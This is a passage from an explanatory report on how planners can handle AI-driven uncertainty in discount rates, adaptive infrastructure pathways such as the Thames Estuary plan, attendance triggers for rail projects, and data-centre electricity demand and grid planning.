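The same paper gives several exceptions. If AI makes people less certain of their future income, they may save more as a precaution and push rates down. Rates might not rise if AI keeps inventing things that people badly want to buy, because extra money would then stay nearly as valuable to the rich as it is now. Rates might also not rise if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours, since growth that raised everyone's income equally would leave nobody feeling richer.

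The most developed objection rests on inequality. In Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains the mechanism: good news about AI could shift wealth to people who own risky assets. The households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds would then expect to be poorer, even though the economy was growing faster.

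### What bond markets show

Investors do not appear confident that explosive growth is close. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but well within the historical range. AI may not have caused the rise. Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains much of it, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that some economists blame expected government deficits.

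A rate of 2.75 per cent is compatible with a fair chance of explosive growth. Suppose the rate would be 2 per cent without transformative AI, and that a bond's payout in 30 years would be worth almost nothing to investors in a world of explosive growth. On Chow and colleagues' theory, a one-in-five chance of that world would raise the rate to 2.75 per cent. The true rate without AI is unknown, so this doesn't show that investors expect such growth, only that calm bond markets are compatible with futures that economists consider unlikely but possible.

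Andrews and Farboodi looked for a more direct signal by tracking American bond yields in the periods around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies they should have risen. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

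In the simplest model, that result means investors either cut their forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points per release or came to think that an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, was slightly less likely. The result could also reflect inequality of the kind Maresca describes, or an expectation that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

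The results also depend on which AI models are studied. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. The combined effect of AI news on interest rates may therefore be small.

Economists are just as divided. Robeco's *Divergent* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll in which nearly 60 per cent of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. But Barclays has concluded that higher productivity and heavy investment point to a higher neutral rate, according to a Reuters column.

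Low interest rates on safe bonds would not necessarily mean a low discount rate for a railway, because railways are risky. In Maresca's model, the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6 per cent to more than 20. The benefits of an average public project move a little less than half as much as the stock market, so a premium of 20 per cent could add about 9 percentage points to a project's discount rate even with safe rates at zero. This is a rough calculation, and governments can bear risk more cheaply than private investors. But it means a planner should test a high discount rate whether Chow and colleagues or their critics are right.

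### Official rates and distant benefits

Official discount rates in Britain and the United States have recently moved in opposite directions. Britain lowered its headline rate to 3 per cent after *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended a safe rate of 2 per cent plus 1 per cent for risk. The review also recommended 2.5 per cent from year 31 and 2.25 per cent from year 76. In the United States, the White House budget director withdrew newer guidelines and restored a 1992 version, whose standard rate is 7 per cent (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

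The American and British discount rates differ partly because they are based on different things. The American rate is based on what private investors could earn with the same money. Britain took a similar approach until 2003, then switched to a rate based on how society values present against future consumption, as HM Treasury explains.

| Real discount rate | Value today of £100 in year 50 | Basis |
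|---|---|---|
| 3%, then 2.5% from year 31 | £25 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
| 3.5% | £18 | Britain's former headline rate, held constant |
| 7% | £3.40 | American guidelines of 1992 |
| 8% | £2.10 | A future with fast growth |

The British formula would give a discount rate of roughly 8 per cent if AI brought fast growth. With Freeman and Groom's numbers, the rate is 1 per cent plus 1.25 times the growth in consumption per person. Karger and colleagues' AI experts expected GDP growth of 5.3 per cent after rapid AI progress, which would give a rate of about 7.6 per cent if consumption per person grew as fast as GDP. The economists expected 3.5 per cent, which would give about 5.4 per cent on the same assumption.

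Freeman and Groom consider growth between 1 and 1.75 per cent plausible, a range that excludes both of these forecasts. But they recommend reviewing the discount rate at least every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change materially or market rates move well away from the official one.

Small changes in the discount rate can reverse a decision. Suppose the benefits of the invented tunnel arrive in equal amounts over 60 years. At 3 per cent they are worth 11 on average, so the tunnel is worth building at a cost of 10. At the old British rate of 3.5 per cent they are worth 9.9, slightly less than the cost. At 8 per cent they are worth 4.9 on average, and only 8 even in the high case.

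However, planners who raise the discount rate for fast growth should also revisit their other assumptions. If people become much richer, they will probably pay more to save an hour of travel. Suppose the value of the tunnel's benefits grows by 5.6 per cent a year, the growth rate that gives a discount rate of 8 per cent in the British formula. The average benefit is then worth 12.9 and the tunnel passes again. The worst future for a commuter tunnel is one where the economy grows quickly but few people travel to work, because the discount rate rises and the benefits do not. Freeman and Groom criticise some British departments for a milder inconsistency: the growth they assume for benefits doesn't match the growth behind the discount rate.

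Uncertainty about growth is also the main argument for discount rates that decline over time. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent permanently. The planner should average the present values, not the rates. £100 in year 50 is worth £37 at 2 per cent and £2 at 8 per cent, an average of about £20, which is equivalent to a single rate of 3.3 per cent. The equivalent rate is 4.5 per cent for year 10 and 2.7 per cent for year 100. The further ahead the benefit, the more the average depends on the low rate, because the present value at the high rate shrinks to almost nothing.

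Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption growth since 1830 could not justify much of a decline in the discount rate over time. Their schedule declines because growth might settle into a different long-run pattern, and many of the people they surveyed expected it to slow. Adding a chance of fast AI growth would raise the rate for the next few decades much more than the rate for the distant future. Disagreement about AI is therefore a reason to use a schedule that starts higher and falls more steeply, rather than a flat 8 per cent.

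Planners in Britain may have trouble testing this, because Freeman and Groom advise against trying several discount rates on the same project. They want one rate for each level of risk and time horizon, which makes sense for comparing hundreds of ordinary road schemes. For very large projects that could change the economy, they recommend a separate, more detailed analysis of welfare effects. A new railway or power station that will still be in use in 2090 deserves that treatment, with a growth rate and a matching set of benefits for each AI future.

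They also advise accounting for obsolescence in the estimate of benefits rather than in the discount rate. Adding two percentage points to the rate because AI might make a tunnel useless is roughly the same as assuming a 2 per cent chance each year that the tunnel loses all its passengers. That assumption treats a collapse in 2030 and one in 2045 as equally likely, and reduces the tunnel's estimated benefits even in futures where AI increases passenger numbers.

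## Deciding in advance when to change course

A city that pays for the option to stop or extend a railway wastes its money unless somebody uses the option in time. The parking garage's owner could wait for two years of excess demand before adding a level. A public body has to act on much earlier evidence, because it must win political approval, find the money and perhaps build for ten years.

An adaptive pathway, a planned sequence of actions with agreed conditions for moving from one to the next, is meant to let planners decide in advance when to change course. Dutch water planners developed the method after new national climate scenarios in 2006 forced officials to revise regulations and plans based on the old ones. Marchau and colleagues explain that the government wanted plans that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. The planners therefore first asked under what conditions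 a policy would fail, then used scenarios to estimate when. This order suits planning for AI because AI forecasts change far more often than climate scenarios do. If a new forecast changes the year in which a railway is expected to run short of passengers, planners can still use the same estimate of how many passengers it needs.

### Mapping the alternatives

The planner first finds the tipping point, the condition at which the present plan stops meeting its goal. Suppose the invented city has begun the first stage of its new line and wants fares to cover the railway's running costs, which requires 210,000 commuters a day. If the centre keeps its million jobs and half of the workers who attend still come by rail, the plan reaches its tipping point when attendance falls from 60 to 42 per cent.

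The next step is to list what the city could do instead, how long each action would take and when it too would fail. The city could cancel the second stage, reroute it past homes and hospitals, move trains from the morning peak to middays and weekends, or replace part of the service with buses. Some choices rule out others. If the city cancels the second stage, it can still build there later unless it sells the land to developers.

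Marchau and colleagues demonstrate the mapping on an invented river, the Waas, where low water stops boats for 29 days in an average year and the goal is about seven. They tested four actions in 30 simulated futures running from 2000 to 2100:

| Action | Cost | When it stops working if the climate gets much drier |
|---|---|---|
| Small ships | €40 million | After 2100 |
| Medium ships | €40 million | 2004 |
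| Small-scale dredging | Up to €20,000 a year | 2082 |
| Large-scale dredging | Up to €220,000 a year | After 2100 |

The preferred plan starts with small-scale dredging, which costs very little and leaves every other action available. Buying small ships immediately would also work for the whole century, but it would cost €40 million to address a problem that small-scale dredging might solve. Few real projects have such a cheap first step.

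Planners often draw the result like a metro map. Each line is an action, with interchanges where planners could switch to another action and a terminus where the action stops working. Planners can only move forwards along the lines. The map can also show when a new action becomes worth taking, for example because it has become cheaper. For the ageing tunnel, an 18 per cent fall in construction costs would make a new action worth taking.

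### Signposts, triggers and people

A signpost is a quantity the planner monitors, and a trigger is the value at which a prepared action starts. The trigger has to come early enough to finish the action before the tipping point. It also has to be reliable, with few false alarms or missed signals. Marchau and colleagues warn against simply monitoring the goal. If the goal is to prevent rare floods, decades may pass before the record shows a trend, so it can be better to watch something that changes steadily, such as sea level.

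Someone also needs the power and the money to act. The National Academies' *Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026), a guide for American transport agencies, recommends that they ask in advance which funds they could move, and how, where and when they would do it.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used this approach to manage flooding since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments to protect 1.42 million people. The barrier's engineers expected it to last until 2030. In its *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014), the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, rejected making one huge investment at the start because it could become a "white elephant" if flood risk rose more slowly than predicted.

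The agency instead described four kinds of option: improve the existing defences, store tidal water on marshes, build a new barrier downstream, or build a barrier with locks so that ships could pass while it was closed. It found that improving the old barrier and building a new one would require the same work until 2070. It could therefore wait until 2050 to choose, provided that councils protected the land for each option and engineers gave new walls foundations strong enough for the walls to be raised later.

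The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls, new development and public attitudes to flooding. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. The clearest limit is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, above which there is too little time for maintenance. Raising the walls upstream delays reaching that limit, because the river can then take higher tides with the gates open. When new evidence comes in, the agency keeps the required wall heights fixed and changes only the dates.

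Some indicators have been much more useful than others. The monitoring review for the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) found that sea level at Southend had risen by 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911 but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, a clear acceleration. Thames Barrier closures showed no statistically significant trend after almost 40 years, with 50 in the year to mid-2014 and more than ten in only two other years. River flows had mostly increased over 30 years, but the agency couldn't tell whether that was chance. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that helps with this problem by simulating future closures under many combinations of sea level, tides, storms and forecasting errors.

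The first full update brought several dates forward. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050. The deadline for choosing the barrier's successor moved from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval. The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream walls from 5 years to 10 to 15 years. Slow institutions therefore caused some of the lost time, but none of the ten indicators directly measured how quickly institutions acted.

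Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than anticipated. The newspaper reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier might take 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion, whereas the original plan had put all spending from 2050 to 2100 at £6–7 billion in the prices of the time. The latest date for starting follows from the longest construction time:

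2050 − 30 = 2020

2060 − 30 = 2030

The 2040 decision date is early enough only for a barrier that opens in 2070 or later. If London needs one by 2050, work should have started in 2020. If it needs one by 2060, ministers have until 2030 to decide. The Environment Agency is due to finish reviewing the options that year, according to its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*. The agency could gain some time by raising the upstream walls sooner, and it already intends to stop closing the existing barrier for smaller river floods by 2035.

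The adaptive plan has still probably done better than a fixed one would have. It kept several sites available and exposed the problem while there were decades left. But keeping every option open also made it easy to postpone choosing one. A plan that depends on AI indicators will need wider margins than one that depends on sea level, which changes slowly and is well measured.

### What to watch for AI

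The table gives six measures that could help a city see how AI is changing demand for its infrastructure, though none would be enough alone. The delays are approximate. A firm energization date is when a grid company has committed to supplying a data centre with power, not when the developer hopes to get it.

| Signpost | Source | Publication delay | What it would change | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
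| Employment by occupation and age | Payroll records like those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues; official labour surveys | One to two months | Size of office districts and peak rail capacity | Hiring of young people can fall for reasons other than AI, and small samples make city figures unreliable |
| Workplace attendance | The monthly survey by Barrero and colleagues; office entry records | About two months for the survey, days for entry records | Later stages of a commuter line | A temporary shock can look permanent, and attendance can rise while the number of workers falls |
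| Office vacancy | Property-data companies such as CoStar | A few weeks after each quarter | Office conversions and land for new offices | Tenants keep paying for empty space until their leases end |
| Robotaxi trips | Operators' reports to regulators, such as California's | One to three months after each quarter | Rail share, bus routes and station parking | Passengers may have switched from taxis, not trains |
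| Firm energization dates for data centres | Grid companies' connection agreements | No regular schedule, so planners may have to ask | Substations and power stations | Dates slip, and a site may use much less power than its agreed maximum |
| Construction productivity | National statistics offices | Several months, followed by revisions | When to build a postponed tunnel | Factory-made parts may count as manufacturing, and a year with fewer difficult projects looks like progress |

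Office vacancy is the slowest to react. Suppose every firm in a district suddenly needs half its space, and a tenth of the leases end each year. After three years, firms will have given up only 15 per cent of the space, although half the desks have been empty all along. Space that tenants offer to sublet would show the change sooner.

The city's own ticket gates give the fastest reading because they count passengers every day, and that count is the product of jobs, attendance and rail share. But the gates can't show why passengers have left. If offices have closed, the city might turn them into homes, but if people have moved to robotaxis, it may need to ration road space. Once the gates show a drop, the city should use the other signposts to choose a response.

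### How much time a trigger leaves

The same fall in attendance can take nine years or three. If attendance falls by a constant proportion *d* each year, the time until it is 30 per cent below its starting level is:

years = ln(0.70) ÷ ln(1 − *d*)

At 4 per cent a year that is 8.7 years, and at 12 per cent it is 2.8.

Suppose the city responds by building a different line, which takes ten years. Even if work began on the first day of the decline, the line would open more than a year late in the slow case and seven years late in the fast one. If attendance fell by more than about 3.5 per cent a year, no trigger based on attendance could start the work early enough for the line to open in time.

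Quicker actions are more likely to succeed. Suppose the trigger is a 10 per cent fall in attendance, from 60 to 54 per cent. The city then needs about eight months before it can act: two for publication, three for a second reading and three for the council to decide.

| Annual fall in attendance | Years until the trigger | Years until the tipping point | Years left to carry out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
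| 4% | 2.6 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 8% | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The city can halt the second stage within 1.3 years. This saves the whole cost if the city has not signed the contract; otherwise, the saving depends on how soon the trigger comes. Suppose the second stage costs £5 billion, spread evenly over five years, and attendance starts falling on the day work begins. If attendance falls by 12 per cent a year, the city can stop after a year and a half, with £3.5 billion unspent. A slower decline, though the easier case for a new line, leaves less to save because it takes longer to reach the trigger. At 4 per cent a year, the city stops after more than three years, with only £1.8 billion unspent.

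Without a break clause, the cost of cancelling could use up most of that saving, as it could have for HS2.

### False alarms and ignored triggers

A trigger close to today's level gives more warning, but chance is more likely to set it off. Suppose the city's quarterly attendance readings vary around the true level with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If true attendance stays at 60 per cent, each reading has a 2.3 per cent chance of coming in below 54. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

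1 − 0.977⁴⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

Requiring two low readings in a row cuts this to about 2 per cent and adds a three-month delay, which is worth accepting even in the fast case.

It would not have helped in 2020, though, when the readings were accurate but much of the fall was temporary. The first trigger should therefore lead to a reversible step, such as a pause before signing the next contract. Cancellation should require further evidence that the change will last, such as firms that use AI giving up their leases.

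Officials may also see that a trigger has been reached and do nothing. Marchau and colleagues note that politicians may resist committing themselves to future actions. They have some reason to, since councillors in 2034 may have different priorities from those who set the trigger in 2027. Responsibility for acting may also lie with people who never agreed to the plan. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the Thames's fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length. An 1879 law lets it repair neglected walls in much of London and charge their owners, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners carry out maintenance.

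A city can make inaction harder by having the second stage lapse unless the council votes to continue after a named official has published the latest readings. Councillors could still build it, but they would have to do so openly. The city should also write down how it calculates each signpost, because an official who dislikes a reading may be tempted to redefine the signpost.

### When AI moves faster than the monitoring

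The most serious objection is that these methods were designed for problems that develop more slowly. Marchau and colleagues accept that adaptive planning works best when an action can be completed quickly relative to the pace of change. That condition may not hold for AI, particularly if, as Forethought expects, the uncertainty clears only when the events are imminent.

Planners can partly answer this objection by preparing early. If choosing a route, buying land and getting permission take five of the new line's ten years, the city can do all of that in advance and leave only five years of construction. Construction would then just fit within the 5.5 years that the trigger leaves if the decline is 4 per cent a year, but not if it is 8 or 12 per cent.

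In the fastest case, the city can use only actions that take less than about 16 months, such as retiming trains, moving buses or using a break clause. Otherwise, it has to rely on what it has already built. A planner who takes this case seriously should make the first stage useful on its own and not count on a trigger to correct it.

Preparation also costs money, whether or not the city ever uses it. Permissions expire, and land that a city holds for a railway can't have homes on it. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says the agency will need rights to land for every option until it chooses one, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. A city should therefore prepare most thoroughly for actions that would help in several futures. For example, a strip of land that could take a railway, a busway or a power cable is a better purchase than one that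 suits only a metro.

Fast AI progress might also shorten some lead times, for example if robots could build a tunnel in half the time. Land purchases, public consultation and legal challenges would then make up a larger share of the delay, so dealing with them early would be more worthwhile.

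## Power plants and grids

New electricity customers can arrive before anyone has built the plants to supply them. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that large data centres, which house the computers that run AI, often arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new plants and lines typically take three to seven years. A utility that waits for the demand to appear will build too late, but if it builds as soon as a developer announces a project, the project may never come.

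### How much power data centres may need

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose projections many governments use, published its latest annual outlook in November 2026. It expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used about 415 TWh in 2024, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports growth of 17 per cent the following year, which implies about 485 TWh in 2025. Demand would then have to grow by 15 to 16 per cent a year to reach 1,000 TWh by 2030, slightly slower than in 2025.

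This forecast has hardly changed despite a year and a half of heavy investment. In 2025 the IEA expected 945 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that shortages of energy equipment and computer parts have kept its central projection close to that figure.

The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's "stated policies" scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. A second scenario includes only policies already in law, and a third works backwards from limiting global warming to 1.5C. The three scenarios differ in their assumptions about energy and climate policy, so the gaps between them are a poor measure of uncertainty about AI.

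In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA judges that shortages have made very fast growth in demand before 2030 less likely. After 2030, demand could exceed the agency's earlier high case if factories catch up and energy-hungry uses of AI spread. This is awkward for anyone ordering a power station now, because the station will probably open just as the forecasts become less certain.

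Some published ranges add little because they mostly reflect the growth rates assumed. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that six technology companies will use between 239 and 295 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 118 in 2024. That range comes largely from assuming that the companies' sites expand by 15, 25 or 35 per cent a year.

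### Why the numbers differ

The highest estimates of data centre electricity demand come from adding up proposed projects. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, developers have proposed 140 data centres in Britain that could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The growth in data centre electricity use that the IEA expects worldwide by 2030 is equivalent to about 59 GW running constantly. Even if the British sites used only 70 per cent of their maximum, they would account for about 60 per cent of that growth, which is not believable.

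Part of the explanation is that developers request more connections than they need. A company that wants one 1 GW campus may apply in three places and build wherever it gets power first. Each utility receives a plausible request for 1 GW, but a national forecaster who adds up the requests gets 3 GW. If the three sites are equally likely to be chosen, each utility has a one-in-three chance of having to supply the full 1 GW and a two-in-three chance of supplying none of it.

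Shortages limit how many projects developers can finish. The IEA lists memory, chip packaging, turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that grids are now a tighter limit than chips. A new power line brings extra demand if the grid is the limit, but mostly changes where data centres go if chips are.

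Morales also reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites in its outlook, with a combined projected capacity of about 50 GW. At full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, which is most of the growth in electricity use the agency expects from all data centres by 2030. The forecast is too low unless many of these sites open late or run well below capacity.

Efficiency is harder to forecast than construction. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task is falling at a rate without precedent in the history of energy, but that more people are using AI and that AI agents need more power. Total use is the product of the two:

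electricity = number of AI tasks × energy per task

Suppose the number of AI tasks grows 20-fold by 2030. If energy per task falls by 90 per cent, the electricity used for these tasks doubles, but if it falls by 95 per cent, electricity use doesn't change. A forecaster could therefore be nearly right about both quantities and still be wrong about whether the country needs new power stations.

Local opposition can reduce electricity demand or supply. A town that rejects a data centre removes it from one utility's forecast, though the developer may build it in another utility's territory. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) notes that renewable energy projects are the fastest way to add supply, but that community opposition can delay them by years.

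The employment futures are a poor guide to electricity use. If firms replace most office workers with AI, train travel could fall while data centres use more electricity. But if AI becomes both very capable and very efficient, train travel could fall without much new demand for power. An electricity planner therefore needs to vary AI's efficiency and the number of AI tasks separately from employment.

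### Plans in Louisiana, Texas and the eastern states

Three American cases show how differently utilities and grid operators are planning for these customers. Entergy Louisiana owns both power plants and wires, and a state commission approves what it builds. Xie and colleagues describe the utility's plan for Hyperion, a 2 GW campus that Meta announced in December 2024. The commission approved three gas-fired units totalling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar power. Meta agreed by contract to cover the plants' revenue requirement, meaning their costs plus the utility's permitted profit.

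Here the forecast is essentially one customer's order, so the utility does not have to guess how many requests are real. But the order still changed in 2026, when Meta expanded the plan to 5 GW of computing capacity. The approved gas units could supply less than half of that at full output.

In Texas, private investors decide which power stations to build, and they earn money mainly by selling electricity. In 2025 the grid operator, ERCOT, forecast that data centres for AI and cryptocurrency would add 33 GW of demand by 2031, according to Crosier and colleagues. That is 36 per cent of the state's record peak of 91 GW. ERCOT has since projected that total peak demand could reach 175 GW by 2032. Developers plan roughly 100 GW of data centres in the state.

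ERCOT has responded by screening projects. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (Dong, Talkington and Xie, 2026) describes a process called Batch Zero, in which a large project has to meet conditions on commitment and completed studies before ERCOT includes it in system-wide transmission studies. ERCOT also adjusts the figures that transmission companies give it. These steps help it decide which requests to believe, but a serious developer with land and money can still be wrong about how much computing people will buy in 2035.

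PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power companies offer to have capacity available in a future year. Its demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2,000 MW, mostly because of data centres. The July 2026 auction attracted about 525 MW of new capacity for that year, roughly a quarter of the increase. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40 per cent of the costs in the previous auction, in December 2025, to data centres that had not yet opened.

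| | Entergy Louisiana | ERCOT | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | One campus, first 2 GW and now 5 GW | 33 GW of new data centres and crypto mining by 2031 | About 2 GW added to the forecast for 2028–29 |
| New supply | 2.26 GW of gas and up to 1.5 GW of solar | Whatever investors choose to build | 525 MW of new capacity in the latest auction |
| Who bears the risk of unused plants | Meta while it is paying, and possibly other customers afterwards | Investors | Investors, though customers pay for capacity bought on a high forecast |

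Residential bills rose by 20 per cent in parts of New Jersey, which is in the PJM grid region, and both candidates for governor in 2025 campaigned on electricity prices. Data centres were only one cause of the increase, because bills also include fuel, transmission and local distribution.

### Why investors may build too little

High prices should attract new power stations, but each new station lowers the price that all the others receive. Crosier and colleagues built a simple model of the Texas market to study this. The price settles where:

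supply = ordinary demand at that price + data-centre demand at that price

The model starts with 55 GW of ordinary demand, 8 GW of data-centre demand and a price of $30 per megawatt-hour. Ordinary demand would grow by 3 per cent a year at that price. Data centres respond less to higher prices than other customers do. Putting three combinations of growth into the model's equations gives these prices after six years:

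| New supply a year | New data-centre demand a year | Price in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 GW | 6 GW | $30 |
| 3 GW | 6 GW | $42 |
| 7.8 GW | 3 GW | $21 |

An investor who builds for 6 GW a year and gets 3 GW sells electricity for 30 per cent less than expected. An investor who builds too little gets a higher price for every unit from existing plants. Each company therefore has reason to build cautiously, even when the state needs more power. Customers do better with a surplus, which lowers their bills as long as investors take the loss, whereas a shortage raises bills by 40 per cent. The model leaves out power cuts and transmission limits, so its prices are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

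In a state like Louisiana, a regulator can order or approve plants that investors would avoid. But the utility then recovers its costs from customers, even if the plants turn out not to be needed.

### A 40-year plant and a 12-year customer

Utilities often spread the cost of a plant over 30 or 40 years, because a shorter period would make each year's charge much higher. A data-centre company may agree to buy power for only 10 to 15 years. That is a long commitment for a business whose computers may be obsolete in five, and few companies would promise to buy power in 2065 for a technology that nobody can yet describe. When the contract ends, the utility has to find another buyer or charge its other customers for the rest of the plant's cost.

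Regulators can limit this risk in several ways:

| Protection | What the data centre agrees to | What other customers still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | Pay for most of its reserved power even if it uses less | Costs that remain after the contract ends |
| Exit fee | Pay a lump sum if it leaves early | Any costs above the fee |
| Collateral | Provide a deposit or a guarantee from its parent company | Losses larger than the security |
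| Interruptible supply | Cut its use when the grid is short of power | The cost of lines to the site |
| Customer-built generation | Pay for its own power station | The cost of backup when that station fails |

In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved a large-load tariff for AEP Ohio, which sets prices and conditions for very big customers. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they will need each month, even if they use less. The obligation lasts 12 years, including up to four years for the data centre to build up its demand. Owners must show that they can afford to meet it, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel or can't meet their obligations.

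AEP Ohio owns wires but not power stations, so the tariff protects people from paying for unused grid equipment. If a utility applied the same terms to a new power station, much of the station's cost would be left uncovered. Suppose a station costs $2 billion, and the utility recovers $50 million of that each year for 40 years, plus a 7 per cent return on whatever it has not yet recovered. A data centre that takes all the power pays $190 million in the first year and slightly less each year after that, as the unrecovered cost shrinks.

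When the data centre leaves at the end of year 12, it has paid about $2.05 billion, more than the station cost to build. But $1.45 billion of that was the return on the utility's money. The utility has recovered only $600 million of the construction cost and still has $1.4 billion to collect. The split then depends on the contract:

| Terms | Data centre still owes | Other customers owe |
|---|---|---|
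| 12-year contract | Nothing | $1.4 billion |
| 15-year contract with an 85% minimum payment | $0.32 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Exit fee equal to the unrecovered cost | $1.4 billion | Nothing |

These values are for the end of year 12 and assume that nobody else wants the station. If a million households shared the cost after a 12-year contract, each would pay $148 in the following year. If new buyers covered 60 per cent of the charge, each household would pay $59.

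The utility could also recover the station's whole cost within 12 years. The data centre's first payment would then rise from $190 million to about $307 million, which might lead the company to go elsewhere. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the state should accept that loss, but if the company refuses to pay for the station it needs, other customers bear the risk that its business fails.

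Collateral matters most when a company fails. Under the 15-year contract, the $320 million is worth nothing to other customers if the data centre belongs to a bankrupt subsidiary with no guarantee. Another AI company may take the power if the first left because it chose a bad site, but buyers may be scarce if demand for AI falls everywhere, since many data centres could then leave in the same year.

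Interruptible supply reduces how much utilities need to build, because they size their systems for a few hours of very high demand. A data centre that agreed to switch off for 50 hours a year would lose less than 1 per cent of its running time. Companies can postpone some training of AI models, but postponing answers to users' questions is harder. On-site batteries help only for short periods.

Some data-centre developers build their own power stations. The 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has permits for about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines, according to Xie and colleagues. This puts more of the risk on the developer, although the campus still has a grid connection. The IEA reports that most on-site gas projects are at an early stage. It also reports that data-centre companies' agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors have grown from 25 to 45 GW. Planners should not count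 these agreements as built capacity.

### When each data centre arrives whole or not at all

Transmission planners can't avoid the problem by building for average demand. If a 3 GW data centre has a 50 per cent chance of opening, a line that can carry 1.5 GW will be either too small or unnecessary. Dong and colleagues tested ways to plan for such uncertainty on a simplified 21-point model of the grid in the mid-Atlantic states. Xie, one of the three researchers, sits on the board of PJM, the region's grid operator.

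They placed seven possible data centres of 3 GW each on the network. Each either opens or doesn't, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations. The planner chooses which lines to strengthen before knowing the outcome. The model then routes power through the network as well as it can and counts the demand it can't meet:

expected total cost = annual investment + $10,000 × expected megawatt-hours not supplied

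The study compared three main approaches. The first builds for every proposed data centre. The second, screening, builds only for projects whose probability is above a threshold. The third, stochastic planning, weights every combination of projects by its probability and minimises the expected total cost. The study also tested planning for the worst combination, which on this network gave the same result as building for every project.

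Screening out unlikely projects can leave a grid short of power. In one example, five projects have an 80 per cent chance of opening and two have a 10 per cent chance. A planner who ignores the two unlikely ones spends only $3.3 million a year, but if a particular one of them opens, the grid falls 121,198 megawatt-hours short in a year, at a cost of $1.2 billion. The stochastic plan costs $18.5 million and cuts that shortfall to 5,555 megawatt-hours. Building for all seven projects costs $43.6 million and leaves no shortfall.

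Dong and colleagues repeated this with 397 sets of probabilities. They also tested what happens when planners get the probabilities wrong, by making a plan with each set and judging it under every other set, a total of 157,212 tests. The average annual results were:

| Plan | Investment, $ million | Total cost if probabilities are right, $ million | Total cost if they are wrong, $ million | Unsupplied if they are wrong, MWh |
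|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for every project | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 0 |
| Stochastic | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.2 | 1,084 |
| Projects at 30% or above | 28.3 | 72.7 | 217.5 | 18,918 |
| Projects at 50% or above | 16.5 | 219.7 | 446.6 | 43,013 |
| Projects at 80% or above | 7.6 | 499.1 | 701.4 | 69,384 |

Stochastic planning is bound to cost the least when the probabilities are right, because it minimises the same cost that the test measures. The tests with wrong probabilities are more informative, and in these it still cost less than building for everything 82 per cent of the time, and less than each of the screening rules more than 90 per cent of the time. It requires slightly less spending than the 30 per cent rule but avoids most of the shortages, because it strengthens lines partly for unlikely projects instead of ignoring them.

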